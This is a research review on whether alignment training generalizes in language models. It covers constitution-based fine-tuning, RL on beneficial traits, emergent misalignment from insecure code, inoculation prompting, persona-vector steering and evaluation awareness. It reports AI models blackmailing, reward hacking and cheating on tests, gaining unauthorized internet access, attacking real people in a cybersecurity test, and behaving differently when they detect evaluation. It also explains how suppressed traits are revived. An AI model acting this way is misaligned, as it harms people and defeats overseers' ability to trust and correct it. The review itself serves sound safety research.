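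The quality of the answers mattered far more than the quality of the questions. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each question and answer, then revise both. When revising an answer, Claude compared it with its constitution, a document that sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without revised questions, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without revised answers, it was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

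Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for actions than from the actions alone. Their experiments support this but do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because a revised answer may also be more careful, more detailed or different in tone.

A small experiment by De la Fuente and Conmy shows why such a control matters. They trained a model to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then counted how often it also boxed its answers to questions on other subjects.

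| Sentence added to each training answer | Answers boxed outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A neutral remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

Stating the policy worked best, but a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced more than half of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy cannot explain this. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Part of the benefit of adding reasons may therefore come from some other change in the text. Boxing an answer is much simpler than making an ethical judgement, so the effect may be a different size in Claude.

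Training on near-copies of the tests also made the tests less informative. It lowered misbehaviour on the three tests, but not on automated audits that covered other kinds of misconduct. The model trained on ethical advice did best on an older version of these audits. Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not. The two models also differ in other ways, so the audits of the experimental models are better evidence.

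### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Neither the documents nor the stories described the test scenarios. Training on a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The models received only a small amount of general chat training afterwards. Models that could recall more of the constitution tended to blackmail less.

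The models had not fully adopted what they read. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the gains would last by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had first been trained on constitutional documents. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the gains would survive long training on mathematics or programming.

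More varied training helped even when the variation seemed irrelevant. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more complex instructions to chats about harmful requests, although the model never needed the tools. The model's behaviour in the agentic tests then improved faster during training. This resembles the benefit of varied source domains in image classification, because the presence of tools no longer distinguished the training chats from the tests.

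They don't present these methods as a complete solution, and don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewards cheating. Their tests cover a limited set of failures, and most experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. They also don't know why documents about the constitution work better than chats with the same content.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies both of Anthropic's approaches to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers fine-tuned the model on chats in which it gives difficult advice and tested it in four unfamiliar settings, including long conversations with a simulated user who has delusions. Fine-tuning helped in all four settings and midtraining helped in most, but the team worked on midtraining for many weeks before getting a positive result. Their early models could list the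 desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

Google DeepMind's work also shows that a model can apply a principle too broadly. To teach good judgement about when to act, the researchers included examples where the model asks the user to clarify an unclear request. Every example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" The examples fitted the intended rule of asking when a request is unclear, but also the simpler rule of always asking.

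### Rewarding good behaviour

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested a different method in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, caution about serious risks, fairness and the ability to explain one's own thinking. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response.

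In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. This would require a software update while most of the robots are working. A good response suggests a workaround or updates only a few idle robots, with a way to reverse the change.

These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning, and ordinary tasks made up the rest. The baseline received the same amount of training on ordinary tasks alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not train the model on explanatory documents first, so any effect had to come from the rewards.

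They then tested the model at increasing distances from the training data.

| Training conversations | Test | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | New conversations about the same traits | Average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 |
| All domains | 53 independently built evaluations | Better on 44, average gain 9.1 points |
| All domains | The 16 of those that use real user data | Better on 14, average gain 3.6 points |
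| All except health and science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to those with all domains |
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17, average gain 11.3 points |

The average gain fell from 20 points on conversations like those in training to 9 points on the independent evaluations. Of the 53 independent evaluations, 30 showed a statistically significant improvement and 3 a significant decline. The health-only result does not contradict the drop in average gain, because it comes from a different, smaller set of evaluations.

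The clearest evidence that the effect can cross domains comes from a model whose added training rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. On programming problems that can be passed only by cheating, the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is still low. On a broad test of misaligned answers, its score rose only from 0.840 to 0.877, which could be chance.

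Several controls make simple explanations less likely:

- Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The rewards therefore mattered, not just the topics.
- The trained model refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But when they compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.
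- The gains on real user data make it less likely that the model only behaved better when it recognized a test. The smaller size of those gains leaves room for some such effect.
- Scores on science, mathematics, programming and instruction following did not fall.

The trained model was also harder to push towards bad behaviour. When the researchers told both models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model. The fine-tuning comparison used a baseline with no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

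It is less clear how far these tests are from the training data. A programming test and a health conversation look very different, but both may measure honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour. Their own data support this only modestly. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average rank correlation of 0.107, which is more than chance would produce but very weak. So a developer can't assume that improving a model on one evaluation has improved it on the others.

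### When the effect did not carry over

The negative result began with an attempt to extend an encouraging study, *Alignment Pretraining*. In that study, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse because its training data describe badly behaved AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data was invented articles and stories in which an AI faces a choice and acts either well or badly.

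The models answered 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer one good action and one bad one. The invented documents were based on 2,671 of these questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before fine-tuning.

| Material about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
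|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement on textbook questions shows that the model had not just memorized answers. But those questions have the same two-choice format and cover similar themes, so they are close to the training documents.

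The benefit lasted through fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining worked almost as well as using them throughout. Tice and colleagues did not test models in conversations or as agents, because their models were too weak for realistic agent tasks, and they did not apply reinforcement learning for reasoning.

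A team at OpenAI led by Tomek Korbak filled both gaps in March 2026. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

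On Tice and colleagues' questions, the versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good behaviour first and the one trained on bad behaviour last. The differences were smaller than in the original study and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order mostly disappeared in seven chat evaluations. The version trained on good behaviour and the one trained on bad behaviour scored about the same on five. The first did better on a blackmail scenario, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version with no documents on all seven. The three versions had similar average scores in tests of agents, which included tests for secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible programming tasks.

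The researchers suggest that documents about AI misconduct may help a model recognize misconduct, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. Tice and colleagues' results offer some support. After fine-tuning, their model with added examples of bad behaviour was less misaligned than the unchanged model. If this explanation is right, documents can affect behaviour without letting developers control whether it gets better or worse.

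### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Documents | Later examples or rewards for good behaviour | Later reinforcement learning | Chat or agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Explanations of a model spec | Yes | None | Large gains |
| Kutasov and colleagues, document training | Discussion of the constitution, and stories | A small amount | Rewards for harmlessness | Large gains |
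| Jagadeesh and colleagues | None | Yes, as rewards | Already part of the method | Gains on most tests |
| Tice and colleagues | Articles and stories about AI choices | Some, mainly about misuse | None | Not tested |
| OpenAI | The same as Tice and colleagues | None | Mathematics, programming and reasoning | No consistent effect |

Most of the apparent conflict between OpenAI's results and those of Tice and colleagues comes from how far the tests were from training. Both found an effect on the two-choice questions, but only OpenAI ran tests further from training, where the effect faded. Distance does not explain why the other studies found gains on chat or agent tests. But OpenAI did find a benefit from documents about good behaviour in the blackmail scenario, which comes from the same family of tests that both Anthropic studies used. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from which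 distant tests each team chose.

The amount of data is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents, while Li and colleagues used 41 million, and Kutasov and colleagues saw a significant improvement from 14 million tokens of stories. A different kind of model might need more, though.

The type of document may matter, but dividing the documents into principles and stories is too simple. Kutasov and colleagues' successful training included fiction, and Tice and colleagues' documents explained why the AI rejected the other action. The Anthropic documents did describe a whole character or set of values, whereas each of Tice and colleagues' documents described a choice in one situation. No one has compared the two kinds on the same model with the same later training.

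The lack of safety training in OpenAI's experiment is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues found that midtraining alone worked far less well than midtraining followed by examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI tested something close to midtraining alone. OpenAI left out safety training to avoid obscuring the documents' effect. If documents mainly change what a model learns from later examples, as they did in the cheese experiment, leaving out that training removed the step through which they work. Kutasov and colleagues' results complicate this explanation, because their documents helped even with little later training on good behaviour.

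Later reinforcement learning could also have weakened the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* gives the most direct evidence because it varied the later training and kept the documents the same. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, a model that had read about the charter followed it 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points. When the researchers let the model reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose by price.

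In OpenAI's results, the expected differences on the two-choice questions remained after reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training did not erase everything the documents had taught. If it removed the effect on distant behaviour, it must have done so without removing the effect on nearby questions.

These results rule out a shortage of documents as the likely cause and show that a test close to the training documents can give a misleadingly good result. They can't separate the effect of lacking safety training from the effect of later reinforcement learning, because OpenAI's pipeline differed from the Anthropic ones in both respects. Adding examples of good behaviour to OpenAI's three versions, before or after the reasoning training, would help to separate the two effects.

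## Can training stop an unwanted trait from spreading?

Fine-tuning data that teach a useful skill may also teach a trait the developer doesn't want, and the model may then show that trait in situations the data never covered. Several methods try to teach the skill without spreading the trait.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests to which the assistant replied with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. Although the training data contained only coding tasks, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This was the original case of emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared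 with 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The second control shows that insecure code alone does not cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant, which harms users when it secretly gives them vulnerable code but not when they ask for it for teaching.

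Two rules therefore fit the original data equally well: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "harm the user". The model partly adopted the second, although no one had chosen it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) cites a finding by other researchers that may explain this: a model can become broadly misaligned with smaller changes to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain.

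### Asking for the trait during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, proposed a remedy that leaves the training answers unchanged:

1. Describe the unwanted trait in a short instruction, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Put the instruction in the system prompt (the text a model reads before a conversation) of every training example that shows the trait.
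3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the instruction before using the model.

One demonstration of the method used school maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. When the training examples included an instruction about Spanish, the model answered in English, often in capitals, although the fine-tuning data contained no capitalized English. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

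Inoculation against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less well. Tan and colleagues did not find this side effect in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, although its results varied with the test prompt. After inoculation against Spanish, Qwen answered in capitalized English 75% of the time when told to be helpful and concise, and 35% of the time when told just to be helpful. After inoculation against capitals, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time with either prompt.

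Tan and colleagues then tried the method on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, and another contained reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded. The third contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require harmful data. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment on all three datasets, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

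The wording of the instruction turned out to be important. The table shows four that Tan and colleagues tried on the insecure code.

| Instruction | Reduced emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| The assistant is malicious and evil | Yes |
| The assistant's code often has a subtle error, but it is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| Placebo: worded like the previous one, but says only that users often ask for code | No |
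| A meaningless string of characters | No |

Even small changes in an instruction's wording had an effect. "You are malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil" worked much less well. An instruction's meaning also doesn't fully explain whether it works. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by an owl-loving copy of itself. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds did not.

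Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The training signal for that choice is proportional to one minus the probability, so the instruction makes it about ten times weaker. The instruction doesn't make capital letters less surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

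In a test of this explanation, a model first learned that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then limited the spread of Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" worked less well for capitals, so the evidence for the explanation is mixed.

If the explanation is right, the instruction has to bring out the trait before fine-tuning begins. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions meant to prevent emergent misalignment often fail to do this, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. Telling the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" brought out more misalignment than the other wordings did.

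### How a suppressed trait comes back

An inoculated model may learn to show the trait only when something like the instruction used in training is present. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" brought misalignment back in models inoculated on insecure code. The prompt "You write secure code" also did so to some extent, even though it describes the opposite of what those models had learned to do.

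Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 answers used a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed this in nine of ten training runs.

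In those nine models, the inoculation instruction itself brought the Hitler persona back almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also revived it at a substantial rate, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. A different inoculation instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts revived it.

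Developers cannot easily tell from a prompt's wording whether it will revive a trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived more of the trait when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation instruction. Similarity between the model's internal activations predicted this effect better than similarity between the texts did.

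Simpler remedies have the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25% when the system prompt specified a code-like template for answers. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat worked better, and the rate was 0.4% even with the template.

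Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tried to make the inoculation instruction impossible to type. They taught a frozen model a new token that stands for the trait, used it as the whole instruction, and deleted it afterwards. They tested this on models trained on reckless sports advice. After inoculation in plain English, typing the instruction made a Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% after inoculation with the new token. The trait was still there, however, and an attacker with access to the weights could bring much of it back in two of the three models tested.

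The new token also failed to stop some traits from spreading. After training on sycophantic examples without inoculation, Qwen affirmed users' wrong answers 30% of the time. Plain English instructions lowered this to 18%, but the new token lowered it only to 27%. In another model, OLMo, both kinds of inoculation raised a harassment score from 9 to about 20 out of 100.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

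In reinforcement learning, an inoculation instruction can change the answers a model writes as well as what it learns from them.

The strongest positive result comes from Anthropic, where Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used inoculation to reduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has since used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. When MacDiarmid's team instead added the inoculation instruction to finished answers and fine-tuned on those, misalignment remained, especially in agent tests.

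Dubiński and colleagues looked for the reason with supervised experiments that imitate parts of reinforcement learning. They instructed models to answer trivia questions incorrectly and trained them on wrong answers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers, the instruction triggered misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help. Including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate was only 6.3% when they removed the reasoning and left the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement may not come from the reasoning.

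The instruction can also make the model misbehave more during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that read about a loophole in a programming task used it on nearly every training problem, then almost stopped when the researchers removed the instruction at test time. Inoculation is meant to produce that drop, but a model that cheats on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them honestly. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that inoculation prompting led models to try risky advice earlier in reinforcement learning than inoculation during midtraining did. Africa and Holmes also cite work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Training on documents may not be able to replace the instruction, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not inoculate models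 against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

### Protecting alignment with a small proxy dataset

A developer can also add examples of good behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues used two settings to test how well this works when the examples are few and do not cover the contexts where the bad behaviour would appear.

| | Medical advice | Maths |
|---|---|---|
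| Model | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2B |
| Training data | Harmful medical advice | Problems about greatest common divisors |
| What the model should learn | To give harmful advice on medical questions only | To do maths better |
| Trait to stop | Misalignment on other subjects | Agreeing with users who are wrong |
| Added alignment data | About 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat | Corrections of wrong claims about capital cities |

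The medical setting stands in for behaviour that is useful in one context and dangerous elsewhere. In the maths data, users sometimes proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it, and their answer was always right. The data therefore fitted two rules, "confirm correct answers" and "always agree". After training, the model was better at maths but also agreed more often with false statements about maths, capital cities and medicine, even when it knew the correct answer.

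Azarbal and colleagues compared seven ways of using the alignment data:

- mixing it into the training data, sometimes with extra weight
- penalizing changes in the model's predictions on it
- penalizing changes in the model's internal activations on it
- removing the part of each training update that points along the update the alignment data would produce
- direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers
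- two methods (Safe LoRA and O-LoRA) that restrict the directions in which the weights can change

The second method minimizes

task loss + λ · D(new model, original model),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original's on the alignment examples.

With every method, better alignment meant learning less of the task. In the medical setting, mixing in the alignment data slightly worsened behaviour on other subjects. Giving that data more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and preference optimization offered the best trade-offs. In the maths setting, removing part of each update worked best, though results varied widely over six training runs. This maths result does not quite fit Azarbal and colleagues' summary that the KL penalty outperformed more sophisticated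 methods.

Alignment data mostly protected behaviour on similar subjects. Corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject, but data on more distant subjects did not. In a simpler experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word. When they retrained it with the colours reversed for words about positive emotions, its accuracy on every other category of word fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored the right colours for that word but not for the rest of its category. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other words, as it does when a developer adds source domains in image classification.

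### Adding the trait so that the model does not learn it

Preventative steering works on a model's internal activations. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions in those activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Kaczér and colleagues describe how to extract the vector for "evil":

1. Ask the model a set of questions under a system prompt that tells it to be evil, and again under one that tells it to be helpful.
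2. Have another model judge the answers, and keep the questions where both prompts worked.
3. Average the activations at a chosen layer over the words of each answer.
4. Subtract the average for the helpful answers from the average for the evil ones.

The resulting vector v is then added to the layer's activations h throughout fine-tuning,

h′ = h + α · v,

where α sets the strength. The developer removes it when training ends.

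Steering a model towards a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the training data would move the model three units in the evil direction. If steering supplies those three units, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the model returns to its starting point when the steering stops. If steering supplies five units, the weights have to learn two units in the opposite direction to fit the data. Real models are not this simple, but the example shows why steering can leave a trait below its original level after it stops.

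In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi applied the method while teaching a model 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level, and accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector after training had the same effect on hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On harmless data, it reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their original levels to almost zero.

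A model's MMLU score can stay stable while its other behavior changes. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that cause hallucination and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, full-strength steering lowered compliance from 72% to 4%, while hallucination was still at 77%. The data had weakened the model's refusals, so steering may mainly have restored them. Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects that differed between safety tests, and on Llama-3.1-8B compliance on one test rose from 8% to 12%. The traits may have remained so strong because Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Each result comes from a single run.

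### The methods side by side

Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns average results over four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The aim is to learn the narrow task without the broad trait, so the first column should be low and the second high. The last column comes from a separate test with a smaller model, whose accuracy was 66.3% before reinforcement learning.

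| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| 5% ordinary chat, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
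| 5% ordinary chat, chosen for effect | 1.0% | 36.3% | Not tested |

Preventative steering cut emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the four datasets, the most of any method, but it also blocked much of the learning on the narrow tasks. In reinforcement learning, it left the model worse at maths than before training. Even when steered at a fifth of the strength, the model learned nothing. This may be because the model has to produce its own attempts while the evil vector distorts its activations. Inoculation did not interfere with reinforcement learning, but it prevented less than half of the misalignment in these experiments. Kaczér and colleagues found it more effective on a 32-billion-parameter model.

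The KL penalty in this comparison applies to the training data rather than to separate alignment data, so it discourages any large change. On arithmetic with swapped operator meanings, a model trained with the penalty scored at most 1%, compared with 30% to 38% without it.

To choose effective chat examples, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately made several models misaligned and picked answers to which these models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. They used models misaligned by training on other domains, so the method does not require seeing the new training data. But the added chat examples resemble the general test questions, so this method is closer to training on target data than the others are. The standard questions might also miss misalignment that a coding cue would reveal, as they did for Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures.

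Random chat worked much better here than in Azarbal and colleagues' medical setting, although both teams added about 300 examples. The kind of chat may explain the difference, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from a more diverse set.

### What the developer has to know

Inoculation prompting and preventative steering need no examples from the situations where the trait would appear, but the developer has to know which trait to suppress. That knowledge is a form of target information, but unlike the group labels and known shifts that helped image classifiers, it describes the failure rather than where it will happen.

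The description can be fairly general. "Malicious" worked even for data about unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues also inoculated a model against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, with an instruction that said the model was evil when the prompt contained "an unusual token" but did not name the trigger. An instruction that called the model evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective, so a description can be too general.

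Naming the trait correctly is also not enough if the model refuses to show it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to extract and steer 53 traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, they could strengthen 28 traits, 24 were already strong, and the method failed on one. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, it failed on six, including "evil". That model refused to write any evil answers, so there was nothing to compare with the helpful ones. Zeng and colleagues got around this by extracting the vector from a version that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral. Adding that vector to the original model raised its evil score to as much as 62 out of 100. They did not test preventative steering, but it needs the same vector, which is hardest to get from the models that refuse most firmly.

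Alignment data involves a similar choice. In the maths setting, Azarbal and colleagues chose examples of disagreement because they knew the model would become too agreeable. They point out that a careful reader could have predicted this from their data, and that subtler flaws might be harder to spot. A general KL penalty avoids the need to name a trait, but it penalizes every departure from the original model, including the skill the developer wants to teach. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers who study these models, so before its discovery a developer fine-tuning on flawed code would have had little reason to inoculate against malice.

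## How far does the comparison between image classifiers and aligned language models hold?

The successful methods for both language models and image classifiers rely on something the developer knows in advance. But most of the failures in domain generalization come from image classifiers, and language models differ from them in ways that could make generalization easier or harder to control.

### What a language model already knows

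A developer can get an ordinary image classifier to ignore colour only through the examples, the augmentation or the training objective. A language model can also read a description of the intended generalization. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a guideline from Claude's constitution that applies even to situations nobody has set up: "Behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed".

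Pretraining also gives a language model some representation of human values. The model learns to predict text in which people argue, apologize and judge each other, which is hard without some notion of what they care about. Fine-tuning may only need to select a concept that already exists, which should take far less data than building one. If each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten examples would reduce a thousand concepts to one. This could explain why 3 million tokens of ethical advice were enough to change how Claude acted as an agent. Similarly, last-layer retraining worked on Waterbirds because the network had already learned to recognize the birds.

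Training may still select the wrong concept. A model pretrained on much of the web probably represents both being honest and being honest only when someone can check. If developers reward only answers they can check, both concepts fit every training example, no matter how many there are. Pretraining makes selection faster, but it also adds more wrong concepts that training could select.

Another reply is that a model can represent a value without acting on it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar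 results in other companies' models. The models that endorsed the shipping charter in conversation but chose crews by price had the same gap between what they said and did.

The Mythos 5 evidence may reflect a false belief rather than indifference to harm, because the model often reasoned during its attacks that its targets were part of the simulation. But its justifications were invalid, and Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

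### Missing labels and rare failures

Researchers had labels for the Colored MNIST target domain, which they did not use in training, so they could tell that invariant risk minimization failed there. For the most important target domains in alignment, there may be nobody who can supply labels. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* distinguishes models that behave well where people can check from models that behave well for the right reasons and can therefore be trusted elsewhere. According to the post, people can still oversee current models by reading what they did, sometimes with another model's help, so the hardest version of the problem is still to come.

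That margin seems to be shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Many of them are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure when some failures are severe. An error rate of one in a thousand is excellent for an image classifier, but it makes an agent unusable if each error is a disaster. If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 30 million tests without a failure, drawn from the same distribution as the uses, to show that ten million uses would cause fewer than one expected disaster.

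The choice of distribution can greatly change the estimated rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet found three of the incidents, or about one in 47,000. As with the hidden subgroups in image benchmarks, the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate in situations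 where harm was possible.

### When a model recognizes the test

An X-ray from a new hospital is the same input whether a researcher or a doctor submits it. A language model, however, may notice signs of a test and respond to them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes its tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives the same figure and reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

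A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem only if its good behaviour depends on that awareness, and training does little to prevent this. Developers can only reward behaviour in situations they set up or review, so most or all of the rewarded situations may contain signs that the model is being checked. "Act well" and "act well when this looks like a test" then fit the training data equally well, so the difference between test and deployment could be a spurious feature.

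Looking like a test is a harder cue to detect than colour in Colored MNIST, because colour's reliability varied between the source domains. If every source situation looks like a test, the cue never varies. Target data may not help either, because staging a target situation to see what the model does creates another test.

Models have a cue that helps distinguish evaluation from deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six models. For every model, the classifier at the best layer scored a random evaluation prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

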